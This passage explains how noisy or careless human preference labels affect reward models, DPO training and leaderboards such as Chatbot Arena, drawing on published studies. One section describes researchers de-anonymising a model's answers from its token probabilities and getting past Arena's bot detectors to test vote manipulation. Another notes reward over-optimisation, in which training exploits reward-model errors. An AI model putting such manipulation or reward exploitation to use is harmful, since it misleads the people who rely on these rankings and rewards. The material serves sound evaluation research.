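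| InstructGPT, 2022 | Unscreened contractors | Ranking of 4–9 replies | Contractors with each other | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| Anthropic assistant, 2022 | Mechanical Turk and Upwork workers | Eight-point scale | Workers with researchers | About 63% | 0.26 |
| Llama 2, 2023 | Vendors' annotators | Forced choice with four strengths | Annotators with each other | Higher on clearer pairs, no rate given | – |

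The kappas in the last column are based on chance agreement of 50%, so each is twice the raw agreement, minus 1. Anthropic's 63% agreement is close to the 62% that de Langis and colleagues later found when Prolific workers judged pairs from Anthropic's data.

These figures are not directly comparable. Agreement with researchers shows how well labellers have learned the researchers' standard, while agreement among labellers can be high even if they all misunderstand it. Agreement also depends on how difficult the pairs are. Stiennon and colleagues found that the least proficient labellers agreed with researchers about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs, and the most proficient agreed about 85% of the time on the easiest. Researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs and 80% on the easiest, and about 95% of the time when they discussed the comparisons first.

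Leaving out ties also raises agreement, and Stiennon and colleagues excluded comparisons on which either person was indifferent. If annotators agree on 90% of 60 clear pairs and 50% of 40 close ones, their overall agreement is 74%. If they call 30 of the close pairs ties and the researcher drops those, agreement rises to 84%, although nobody's judgement has improved. Rankings can raise agreement in a similar way, because a ranking of nine replies produces 36 pairs, many of them between replies far apart in quality.

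The InstructGPT contractors who didn't take the screening test agreed with each other more often than those who passed it. This is surprising because Ouyang and colleagues selected the screened group partly for how often they agreed with the researchers' own labels. But the two groups may have judged pairs of different difficulty.

Anthropic chose not to filter its workers by agreement. Bai and colleagues guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the AI would also judge its replies better, and reading samples of their writing was simpler than checking their choices. The researchers hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would be about as useful, for the effort involved, as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. They banned a few people whose work was very poor and dropped every comparison marked with the weakest preference.

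The preference models trained on this data did much better than plain language models on a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, so a model can evidently learn something useful from data with 63% agreement. The study doesn't show whether filtering the data would have helped, because no second model was trained on filtered data. Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI did make that comparison. They found that a reward model learned less from low-confidence judgements than from confident ones, but that the low-confidence judgements were still worth including. Leaving out the workers who agreed least did not help.

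### More recent figures

Expert annotators still disagree often when both outputs are good. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 16 people with at least a master's degree compare long research reports written by AI. At least three judged each of 5,651 pairs. Fleiss' kappa was 0.428 (95% confidence interval 0.412 to 0.444). Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs.

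The researchers encouraged the experts to spend 10 to 15 minutes on each pair and flagged any finished in under three. One pair in 20 was a gold pair, used to check their work. The researchers had also kept only the two best reports for each question, which made the choices harder. Agreement, measured by kappa, was highest for law and regulation (0.50) and science and technology (0.48), and lowest for daily life (0.37) and the arts (0.35). This may be because taste matters more in the arts, though reports on legal questions may also contain more errors that a reader can check.

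*HREF* (2024) collected four judgements of each pair of AI replies from Prolific workers who were native English speakers with a degree and an approval rate above 99%. On average, each worker's answers matched the others' 67.0% of the time. An automatic judge based on GPT-4 Turbo reached 67.4% on the same measure.

### Whether raters agree with themselves

All these figures compare different people, so they can't show whether anyone would give the same answer twice. Ghafouri and colleagues tested this with two public datasets, which they chose because in the better-known preference datasets the same person rarely sees the same output again. In PRISM, people scored chatbot replies, and in PluriHarms, 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. Both use ratings of single items.

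They used a language model to find pairs of prompts that the same person had rated and that had nearly the same meaning. They called a pair inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points, which was about one standard deviation of the shifts in people's scores.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 of 683 (19.9%) | 240 of 673 (35.7%) |
| Rate for the median rater | 56.4% | 36.7% |

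Neither rate cleanly measures how often people contradict themselves. The PRISM pairs had similar prompts, but only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical replies, and a rater can reasonably give different scores to different replies. An appendix gives a much higher inconsistency rate at the same similarity setting, 54.9% of 43,933 PRISM pairs. In PluriHarms, four of the seven prompt pairs differed in ways that should have changed the score. In one pair, for instance, one prompt asked about gaining the trust of children under 12 and the other about teenagers. On the three pairs the researchers judged equivalent, scores differed by more than 15 points 29% of the time and by more than 30 points 17% of the time.

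The strictest test used 44 cases in which someone in PRISM had scored the same reply to the same prompt from the same model at least 15 points apart. The average gap was 35 points. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases by what they thought had gone wrong:

| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no preference to report | 25 (57%) | A friendly reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
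| Constructed preference: made up on the spot | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer on whether Kanye is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact: confusion or not reading | 4 (9%) | A reply that merely repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled view | 1 (2%) | Agreement with a remark about insurrection scored 63 and 85 |

The idea of a non-attitude comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question months apart. When the exchange is only a greeting, people have little reason to prefer one response over another, but they still have to enter a score on the form.

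The 44 cases show that large reversals happen, but not how often. The researchers selected them for being inconsistent, so the percentages don't describe people who gave steady scores. They also classified the cases by their own judgement, partly according to the type of content. Eighteen cases were greetings and thanks, and the researchers classified all 18 as non-attitudes. This pattern largely follows from their earlier decision that a greeting offers no plausible basis for a preference, although they present it as support for their categories.

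Two reactor prompts in PluriHarms give better evidence of a shared error. One asked how to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and the other asked how to raise its power by changing boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. One person scored their harmfulness 100 and 0, and 24% of people gave them scores more than 30 points apart. The group averages were 79.6 and 64.7, so these differences didn't cancel out, and the first wording seemed more harmful to people in general. On two questions about reverse-engineering software, almost as many people (22%) gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the averages were 48.2 and 49.3 because the differences cancelled out.

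### Removing the inconsistent raters

To test whether inconsistency affects group verdicts, Ghafouri and colleagues used a different measure of inconsistency. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as privacy or self-harm, then calculated how much each person's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation within random sets of the same person's scores. A ratio near 1 means the person scored prompts on the same theme no more consistently than a random set of prompts.

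The 13-point gap in harm ratings comes from this ratio, and the less consistent half of raters gave the more lenient scores. To see how verdicts would change, the researchers simulated panels of five raters and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. The main text reports that filtering changed 18.6% of verdicts, while the appendix reports 17 changed prompts when only the more consistent half voted and 11 when only the less consistent half did.

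This result is less alarming than it sounds, because prompts within one theme can differ greatly in harm. A rater who distinguishes carefully between them will have more varied scores than one who gives them all 100, so the "inconsistent" raters may include some of the most careful ones. Splitting the raters at random would also have changed some verdicts, especially on prompts with average scores close to 50. We would need to know how many before attributing the rest to inconsistency.

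Ghafouri and colleagues argue against relying on better statistical models to correct for the noise. A missing preference, a badly worded question and a real difference in values need different remedies, they say, and errors that lean towards leniency will not average out. A model could correct for a lenient rater, but one answer per item isn't enough for it to distinguish the other three causes.

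Another objection is that the raters were not paying attention. The researchers reply that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and are consistent on unambiguous items, and that the inconsistencies vary with wording and type of content. The effect of wording on the reactor averages supports them, since random clicking would not produce it. Inattention better explains the 44 repeats, because most of the large swings were on greetings and plain facts, where careful readers should have found it easiest to be consistent. The researchers themselves attribute some of the other large swings to raters not reading.

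The study acknowledges that choosing between two concrete replies is sometimes a more direct task than judging an abstract question, and that people probably do have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better. Ratings can also exaggerate how unstable preferences are. Someone who scores two replies 80 and 40 one day and 60 and 20 the next has lowered both scores by 20 points but still prefers the same reply. The study therefore gives good reason to test training data for stability, but it does not measure how unstable pairwise preference judgements are.

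### How random answers shrink what a reward model learns

Random answers weaken the signal in a predictable way. Suppose many workers judge the same pair and a share v of them vote for A. A reward model learns a gap g between the two scores. The Bradley–Terry model turns this into a probability that A wins, σ(g) = 1/(1 + e^(−g)). Training looks for the gap with the smallest average penalty:

penalty = −v ln σ(g) − (1 − v) ln(1 − σ(g))

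The slope of this penalty is σ(g) − v, so the penalty is smallest when σ(g) = v. Solving for the gap gives g = ln(v/(1 − v)).

If workers judge a share q of comparisons and flip a coin on the rest, then v = 1/2 + q(p − 1/2), where p is the share of attentive judges who prefer A. When p is close to 1/2, ln(v/(1 − v)) is roughly 4(v − 1/2), which makes the learned gap about q times the true one. Larger gaps shrink by more:

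| Attentive judges who prefer A | True gap | Learned gap, q = 0.8 | Learned gap, q = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.85 | 0.41 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.52 | 0.66 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.11 | 0.83 |

With enough data, coin flips never reverse the order of two replies, because v is above 1/2 whenever p is. But when q is 0.4, the reward model can hardly distinguish a reply that 99% of people prefer from one that 90% prefer.

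Smaller reward gaps also weaken the last stage of training. When a developer trains a language model against a reward model, a penalty weighted by β usually limits how far the language model moves from its starting point. At the mathematical optimum, the odds of writing A instead of B are the starting odds multiplied by e^(g/β), where g is the reward gap. Stiennon and colleagues set β to 0.05. With that value, a 60% preference multiplies the odds by about 3,300 if every label is attentive, but by about 25 if only 40% are (q = 0.4). Real training stops short of the optimum, but the comparison shows how much careless labels can reduce a preference's effect on the model.

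If workers were equally careless on every comparison, a developer could compensate by lowering β. But if they skim long technical replies and read short friendly ones, the reward model will learn strong preferences about friendliness and weak ones about technical quality. Changing β can't correct this imbalance because it scales both together.

### Shared mistakes and over-optimisation

When workers make the same mistake, a reward model learns it as a preference. Bai and colleagues told workers that lying is not helpful, but did not expect them to check many facts. Workers often preferred replies with broken web addresses.

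A reward model can also have stronger biases than its labellers. Stiennon and colleagues had people make small edits that improved summaries. When an edit also made the summary shorter, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model did so only 62.6% of the time. The team also trained summarising models increasingly hard against an earlier reward model. The summaries improved at first, then got worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. The experiment shows that training can exploit a reward model's mistakes, though these may have come from the limited range of summaries it had seen rather than from label errors.

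### How disagreement limits measured accuracy

Developers usually test a reward model by counting how often it picks the same output as a person. On close pairs, even a perfect model will often miss, because people's own answers vary. *Llama 2* gives the clearest breakdown:

| Strength marked by the annotator | Helpfulness model on helpfulness data | Safety model on safety data |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
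| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

An overall accuracy of 63% therefore partly reflects how many close pairs the test contained. Meta also used the strength grades in training, requiring a larger gap between the scores when an annotator had marked a larger difference. This improved the helpfulness model's accuracy, especially on clearer pairs.

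The highest accuracy a model could reach is at least the rate at which people agree with each other. If a share p of experts prefer the more popular report, an ideal model matches one expert with probability p, while two experts match each other with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never higher. Lv and colleagues call their experts' 71.4% agreement a practical upper bound and conclude that their system, at 65.7%, has closed most of the gap, but 71.4% is the lowest value that bound could take.

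If 83% of experts preferred the same report in each pair, two experts would agree about 72% of the time, but an ideal model would match one expert 83% of the time and a majority of three 92% of the time. If instead the experts were unanimous on 43% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, an ideal model would match the majority only about 71% of the time. The test used majority labels, so the highest achievable score could be anywhere from 71% to 92%, and the system may have much more room to improve than Lv and colleagues suggest.

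### Experiments that reverse labels on purpose

Researchers can measure how much bad labels harm training by deliberately reversing some labels beforehand. When one output is clearly better, a random click picks the wrong one half the time, so reversing 10% of labels has the same effect as random clicks on 20% of comparisons. If the responses that failed the AI tests were random clicks, they would reverse about 3% of labels on Prolific, where 6% failed, and about 20% on Mechanical Turk, where 41% failed.

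*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested how reversed labels affect direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The researchers trained one model on the original labels and others on labels with some reversed, then compared their answers to 2,000 prompts. A win rate of 50% against the model trained on the original labels would mean that the reversed labels did no harm. The win rate was 45.9% with 10% of labels reversed and 34.5% with 30% reversed.

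The researchers' method, which gives less weight to labels that look unreliable, had a win rate of 53.4% to 55.1% across the same range. Since it beat ordinary DPO trained on the original labels, part of its advantage must come from something other than correcting the reversed labels. It may have corrected errors already in the data, or it may be a better way to train. A reward model scored the answers, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference people would notice.

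Real errors are probably more common on some pairs than on others, so *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) made the chance of a reversed label depend on the pair. As the share of reversed labels rose, every existing method became much less accurate at identifying the preferred reply. Ordinary DPO was among the most sensitive, while methods designed for noisy labels were moderately robust. The paper's new method, which also learns which pairs are likely to have reversed labels, performed consistently across conditions.

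One common correction assumes that every label has the same chance ε of being reversed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the formula, in which L is the training penalty for the label as recorded and L′ is the penalty if the label were the other way round:

corrected penalty = [(1 − ε)L − εL′] / (1 − 2ε)

If ε matches the actual share of reversed labels, their effects cancel out on average, but the formula amplifies the remaining fluctuations. It multiplies L by 1.125 when ε is 0.1 and by 1.75 when ε is 0.3. At 0.5 it divides by zero, because labels that are reversed half the time contain no information.

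The correction also needs an estimate of ε, which is hard to get from disagreement alone. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in Anthropic's public data are noise. If labellers gave the less popular answer 39% of the time on every pair, two of them would agree on only 52% of pairs, well below the 62% that de Langis and colleagues measured. An average of 39% comes close to matching that measurement only if labellers chose at random on about three-quarters of the pairs and were unanimous on the rest. In that case, most of the "noise" would be on pairs where neither answer is better, so a reversed label would be no more wrong than the original.

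### Noise to remove or differences to keep

All these methods treat a minority answer as a likely mistake, but whether it is one depends on the annotators' role. Coyne distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, provide evidence about some fact, or represent the public with some authority to decide how a system behaves.

In OpenAI's summarising project, Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary by their own judgement and trained labellers to match it, so a labeller who disagreed with them was making an error. A majority vote is also defensible when the question is about a fact. When the question is what a community finds offensive, the result should be a percentage, because the developer also wants to know how divided the community is.

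Coyne argues that annotators can have authority, the third role, only if they are a random or representative group and the developer agrees to be guided by them. Few datasets meet the first condition. About 20 people provided roughly 80% of Anthropic's early data, and Bai and colleagues chose their regular Mechanical Turk workers for the quality of their conversations. Keeping every disagreement in such data preserves the tastes of those annotators, who may have little in common with the public.

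High agreement can be a sign that one side has prevailed. In *BeaverTails* (2023), annotators marked whether single answers were harmful, and at first they often disagreed with the researchers about how an assistant should discuss subjects such as gun control or marijuana legalisation. The researchers decided their criteria were too simple and replaced them. Agreement in quality checks rose from 60–70% to 88–92% over two months. This is a success if the annotators' job was to apply the researchers' policy, but if they were meant to represent the public, the new criteria may have removed the differences that the project needed to record.

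Coyne's main recommendation is to split the annotation into separate questions and decide what role annotators should have in each. *Safe RLHF* (2023) shows that splitting can raise agreement. Crowdworkers agreed 69.0% of the time on which reply was more helpful and 66.5% on which was safer, but only 61.7% when they gave one overall preference. Some of the disagreement about the overall choice probably arose because they weighed safety and helpfulness differently. Separate questions leave that disagreement unresolved, and the developer sets the balance between the two during training.

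Evidence from InstructGPT suggests that labellers from one pool of contractors need not differ much in taste. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the labellers they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of the group left out 69.6%. Most of what the models learned was therefore common to the groups. But the labellers came from the same vendors and had passed the same test, so a more varied population might differ more.

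Ordinary training tends to erase a split in preferences even when the dataset records it accurately. If 60% of people prefer reply A and 40% prefer B, the reward model can learn that split exactly. But at the setting Stiennon and colleagues used, training the model to the optimum still multiplies the odds of A by 3,300, so it will almost never write B. A developer who wants to serve both groups needs more than the minority's labels, such as a training method that lets models adapt to the user. Datasets such as Community Alignment, which recorded the choices of thousands of people in five countries, make that possible.

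Training a model on a preference would make little sense if the annotator's choice changes when they see the same pair again. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 others in between. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 project. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering or weighting annotators by the results would produce a better reward model.

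## What unreliable votes do to comparisons between systems

A comparison between two systems uses only the total votes for each, so it can find the better one even when individual votes are nearly worthless. Random clicking still makes the winner's lead look smaller, so detecting it takes more votes.

Suppose careful voters prefer system X to system Y 60% of the time, but 30% of all votes are random clicks. The careful votes give X 0.7 × 60% = 42% of the total, and half of the random clicks give it another 15%. X's win rate therefore appears as 57%. This is the coin-flip formula for a single pair, applied to a whole win rate:

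observed win rate = 1/2 + (1 − r)(w − 1/2)

where w is the win rate among careful voters and r is the share of random clicks. The table shows how many votes a researcher needs for an 80% chance of telling a true 60% win rate apart from 50%.

| Random clicks | Observed win rate | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 190 |
| 10% | 59% | 240 |
| 30% | 57% | 400 |
| 50% | 55% | 780 |
| 70% | 53% | 2,180 |

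If 30% of votes are random clicks, a comparison needs about twice as many votes, by the same inverse-square rule as for single pairs. Another 190 votes cost little, but close contests need far more. If the true win rate is 52%, the same share of random clicks raises the requirement from about 4,900 votes to 10,000.

To rank many systems, researchers fit Bradley–Terry scores to all the votes together. They adjust the scores until each system's expected number of wins, given the opponents it faced, equals the number it won. They can then rank two systems that were never compared directly through their shared opponents. Arena uses a scale like that of chess ratings, on which a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. A 60% win rate is a gap of 70 points, and if unreliable votes dilute that rate to 57%, the gap shrinks to 49.

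If random votes are equally common in every matchup, they shrink the gaps between systems' scores but don't change the ranking, except by chance. If they are more common in some matchups than in others, they can reverse the ranking. Suppose X and Y are each compared only with system Z, and careful voters prefer X to Z 70% of the time and Y to Z 75% of the time. If 10% of the votes on X and 40% of the votes on Y are random, perhaps because Y writes long answers that few people finish, X scores 68% and Y scores 65%. Collecting more votes would then make the wrong ranking look more certain.

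### Three kinds of poor vote on Chatbot Arena

In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025) tested how well the rankings of Chatbot Arena (now Arena) withstand poor votes. They distinguish three kinds. Apathetic votes are random clicks by visitors who have no reason to take care. Adversarial votes come from people trying to promote a particular model. Arbitrary votes come from people who try to choose well but have no clear basis for choosing, either because the outputs are close in quality or because tastes differ.

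The researchers simulated the first two kinds with 55,000 public votes on 64 models. They treated the ranking from these votes as correct, then replaced 1, 5 or 10% of the votes with random ones or with votes for a model that someone wanted to promote. The table shows the resulting ranks of three open models.

| Model | Original rank | Random votes: 1%, 5%, 10% | Promoting votes: 1%, 5%, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
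| Llama 2 7B | 21 | 21, 20, 21 | 23, 21, 17 |
| Llama 2 13B | 39 | 39, 41, 34 | 36, 32, 28 |
| Mistral 7B | 36 | 38, 38, 41 | 34, 34, 29 |

With 10% random votes, two of the three models moved five places, one up and one down. Luck explains these moves better than dilution. The average model in this dataset had about 1,700 votes, which gives its win rate a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points. Replacing a tenth of its votes with coin flips adds a random error of only about 0.5 points. A fresh set of 55,000 genuine votes could easily have moved the models as far. The simulation mainly shows that models in the middle of the table were too close to rank precisely.

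Adversarial votes are more dangerous because they all favor the same model. When they made up 10% of the votes, they raised each of the three models by at least four places. Small shifts in rank still mean little, since Llama 2 7B fell two places when 1% of the votes were cast to promote it.

To promote a model, an attacker has to recognise its answers while the names are hidden. Zhao and colleagues did this by running the target model over each answer and checking how often the next word, or part of a word, was one to which the model gave a high probability. The method recognised 91 to 100% of the target's answers and correctly rejected 87 to 90% of the others. It needs the model's internal probabilities, which the model's developer would have. In October 2024 the team also sent 100 automated prompts to the live site, got past both of its bot detectors, and voted every pair a tie to avoid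 affecting the ranking.

To study arbitrary votes, Zhao and colleagues recruited four computer science students to evaluate answers to open questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students had clear guidelines and unlimited time, and they could ask for clarification. They judged five qualities, including reasoning and writing style, for four pairs of models. Of the 20 resulting values of Fleiss' kappa, 15 were below 0.10, and the highest was 0.27. Agreement was low even when one model was much stronger than the other. The study was small, and it measured agreement on separate qualities rather than on the single overall choice that Arena's visitors make.

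These results make apathetic votes hard to detect. If careful people disagree this much, removing votes that disagree with the majority will remove honest ones too. The researchers suggest checking whether each person's overall ranking of the models resembles everyone else's, because people tend to agree more about models than about single answers. But it takes about 190 votes to distinguish someone who picks the usual favourite 60% of the time from someone who clicks at random, so the check can't assess a person who casts a dozen. The researchers also argue for keeping arbitrary votes, because they show that the models are about equally good at some tasks.

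### How common poor votes are

Zhao and colleagues could not estimate how many of Arena's visitors vote apathetically. *RSI Arena* (2026), a smaller site that ran for four days online and at a conference on language models, gives some indication. It counted a vote only if the voter had had time to read both answers, and it dropped browsers whose votes mostly failed this test. Of 1,685 votes, 1,291 passed these checks and 23% failed. In a later round only 9% failed, and voters passed 161 of 167 attention checks. If all the rejected votes in the first round were coin flips, counting them would have made a 60% win rate look like 57.7%. Arena's much larger group of voters may behave differently.

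Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, examine whether Arena's voters became less careful over time. They analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. If attention had fallen, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes should have moved towards 50%. In 2024 that share showed no trend, with a standard error of 0.13 percentage points a month. This counts against a decline in attention but does not show how attentive voters were at the start.

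The same voters became harder to please. They can also vote that both answers are bad, and for unchanged pairs the share who did so rose by 1.91 percentage points a month in 2024. Win rates from different months are therefore easier to compare than counts of answers voted bad.

Other evidence shows that votes on such sites contain real information. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) notes that early work on Arena found its votes agreed with expert judgement. In *BrowserArena* (2025), where people compare AI agents that use the web, new annotators rejudged some of the original tasks, choosing either agent or a tie. Their majority matched the original vote on 63.2% of questions. The annotators agreed with each other 57.6% of the time, or 83% excluding ties.

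### Arena's safeguards since the study

The Arena team commented on a draft of Zhao and colleagues' paper but does not appear to have published a reply. The team did work on defences with another group, which disclosed an attack to it in August 2024. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) describes the attack, which could change the ranking in an offline copy of Arena with roughly a thousand votes. Arena already had bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote and a system for detecting malicious users. The group estimates that the added defences make an attack substantially more expensive.

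Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records several later changes to how votes are filtered. In July 2025, Arena strengthened a filter for very common prompts, which removes about 10% of votes, and another for prompts meant to make a model reveal its name, which affects less than 4%. In September 2025, it began removing people with statistically anomalous voting patterns, whose votes it describes as arbitrary. This is the safeguard aimed most directly at random clicking, but Arena does not say in the changelog how it identifies these people or how many votes it removes, so outsiders can't tell whether it also excludes sincere people with unusual tastes. When Arena applied its filters more consistently in January 2026, the rankings barely changed.

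In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons. These voters favoured the reply on the left, so Arena added a term for position to its Bradley–Terry model. The correction prevents a model from gaining by appearing on the left more often, but it can't recover the opinions of voters who click left without reading.

Arena's main protection against random errors is its size. Arena (2026) reports more than 82 million votes and 10 million monthly users. But a new model needs only 1,000 votes to be listed, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026). With 1,000 votes against similarly strong opponents, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points on the win rate, or 11 points on Arena's scale.

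The leading models are often closer than that. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) searched for the votes whose removal would change a ranking most. On most of the platforms it studied, removing less than 0.3% of the votes changed the top model, according to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*. Random errors would rarely fall on exactly those votes, so 0.3% random clicking would not necessarily change the winner, but the result shows how small some leads are. If one model beats another by 5,014 votes to 4,986, deleting 29 of its wins reverses the order. Even before the deletion, that lead of 28 is not good evidence that the first model is better, because chance alone gives it a standard error of 100.

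### Asking for a judgement of the whole system

Before these public rankings existed, many researchers compared systems by averaging ratings of single outputs. In *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022), Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that such averages can reverse a person's real preference. Suppose someone values two stories by X at 2.0 and 4.0, and two by Y at 1.1 and 4.1, but has to round each rating up to a whole number. X has the higher true average, 3.0 against 2.6, but Y gets the higher average rating, 3.5 against 3.0. Win rates have a different weakness, because a system may win most comparisons and still be the worse choice if its occasional failures are disastrous.

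Ethayarajh and Jurafsky therefore asked workers about whole systems. Ninety Mechanical Turk workers read stories for five prompts, written by a human and by four sizes of GPT-3 (from smallest to largest, Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci). The workers did not know who had written what. They estimated the chance that one writer was better than another, then rated one story by each writer from 1 to 5. The researchers expected workers to prefer each model to the next smaller one, to prefer the human to Ada, and to have no preference between the human and Davinci.

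| Comparison | Average estimate that the first is better | Difference in average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Babbage and Ada | 68.8% | +0.64 |
| Curie and Babbage | 63.0% | +0.32 (not significant) |
| Davinci and Curie | 57.5% | +0.24 (not significant) |
| Ada and human | 42.0% | −0.82 |
| Human and Davinci | 54.4% (not significant) | −0.39 |

The probability estimates matched all five expectations, while the ratings matched only two. But the ratings also ranked the four models in order of size, and two of the three mismatches arose only because differences between models were not statistically significant. The ratings were also based on less reading, since workers rated one story from each writer but had read five before estimating probabilities. The third mismatch, a preference for Davinci over the human writer, may not have been an error. The researchers expected no preference because people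 in Clark and colleagues' study could not tell GPT-3's writing from a person's, but readers can prefer one text without knowing who wrote it.

The question's wording may also have helped the new method. In all three comparisons between models, workers estimated the chance that the larger one was better, so workers who tend to give high numbers would produce the expected order without reading anything. This tendency can't explain the whole result, because the estimate for Ada against the human was below 50%.

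In their image experiment, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky had workers compare images made from normal prompts with images made from scrambled ones. They excluded anyone whose estimates in the two directions added up to more than 110% for any of four comparisons, which left 29 of 60 workers. The exclusions show that the excluded workers did give high estimates more readily than low ones. The GPT-3 experiment did not use this filter.

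The filter selected for comfort with probabilities. It did not favor a particular answer, because someone who consistently preferred the scrambled images could pass just as easily. It also did not reliably detect random answers. Two random numbers from 0 to 100 add up to no more than 110 about 60% of the time, so someone answering at random would pass all four comparisons 13% of the time. Someone who entered 50 every time would always pass. The workers who passed gave more decisive estimates, which made the preference look stronger, but they may not represent the people whose preferences the researchers wanted to measure. The filter did not create the result, since the unfiltered averages already pointed in the expected direction.

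Asking about whole systems makes each worker consider several outputs together before answering, so a single odd story matters less. Like the side-by-side story ratings, it also gives workers something to compare. But the researcher gets only one answer per worker for each pair of systems, and can't see which outputs the answer was based on.

### Replacing crowdworkers with experts

If crowdworkers click at random on 30% of comparisons, one vote from an expert who has the same tastes but never clicks at random is worth about two of theirs. If they click at random on 60%, it is worth about six. Hiring experts only to reduce this noise therefore makes sense if an expert vote costs less than that many crowdworker votes.

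Experts help more when crowdworkers share a mistake, such as trusting confident answers that contain factual errors. They help less when two outputs are similar in quality, and they can misjudge what the public prefers, because their own preferences may differ from those of the people who will use the system.

### Replacing crowdworkers with AI judges

AI judges suit comparisons that need many quick judgements. Arena trained a reward model on millions of its votes to score new models before enough people had voted. For models released after the training data ended, its scores had a rank correlation above 0.98 with those from live votes. When two models were more than 10 points apart, which corresponds to a win rate of about 51.4%, it picked the better one more than 90% of the time. This is good evidence that the judge reproduces Arena's ranking, including any excessive preference voters have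 for confident answers.

General-purpose language models are less reliable substitutes. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026), AI judges ranked many models by comparing each with the same opponent. With various choices of opponent, the rankings were close to those the judges produced from all pairs, with Kendall's tau between 0.91 and 0.96. But the correlation of these single-opponent rankings with Arena's human ranking was only 0.43 to 0.54. Arena (2026) also found that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people prefer those answers.

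More judgements from the same AI judge do not remove its biases. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) tested this on Arena comparisons, using three judges and five versions of the instructions. With 2,000 comparisons, 95% confidence intervals based on one judge and one version contained the right value only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around that judge's biased estimate.

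Researchers usually check an AI judge by counting how often it agrees with people, which works only if people's answers are reliable. Suppose one output in each pair is better, people pick it with probability h, and the judge picks it with probability j. If their errors are independent, they agree with probability 1/2 + 2(h − 1/2)(j − 1/2). The same formula applies when a researcher checks a careful worker against an expert.

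| People are right | Perfect judge agrees | Judge that is right 60% of the time agrees | Coin flip agrees | Two people agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 55% | 51% | 50% | 50.5% |
| 70% | 70% | 54% | 50% | 58% |
| 95% | 95% | 59% | 50% | 90.5% |

When people's labels are no better than chance, a perfect judge and a coin flip get the same score, so the test validates neither. When people are right 55% of the time, a judge that is right only 60% of the time agrees with them slightly more than they agree with each other, so a researcher could truthfully report that it matches human agreement. With reliable labels, the same judge's weakness is clear, because it agrees with people 59% of the time while they agree with each other 90.5% of the time.

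Elangovan and colleagues found this pattern in real data. On sentence pairs labelled by five people, alpha was 0.72 between an AI model and the human majority, slightly above the 0.70 among the people. On the items where the people disagreed most, the model seemed far better than the people, with an alpha of 0.37 against their 0.04. On the 58% of items where all five people agreed, the model's alpha with them was only 0.83. In three sets of pairwise preference judgements, GPT-4 matched the people's choice on 40 of the 51 comparisons where they were unanimous.

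The comparison on unanimous items is somewhat unfair to the AI, because choosing those items guarantees that the original raters score a perfect 1. Another person would probably have disagreed with them on some items too. A fairer test gives the same items to new raters and to the AI judge, then compares how often each matches the original answer.
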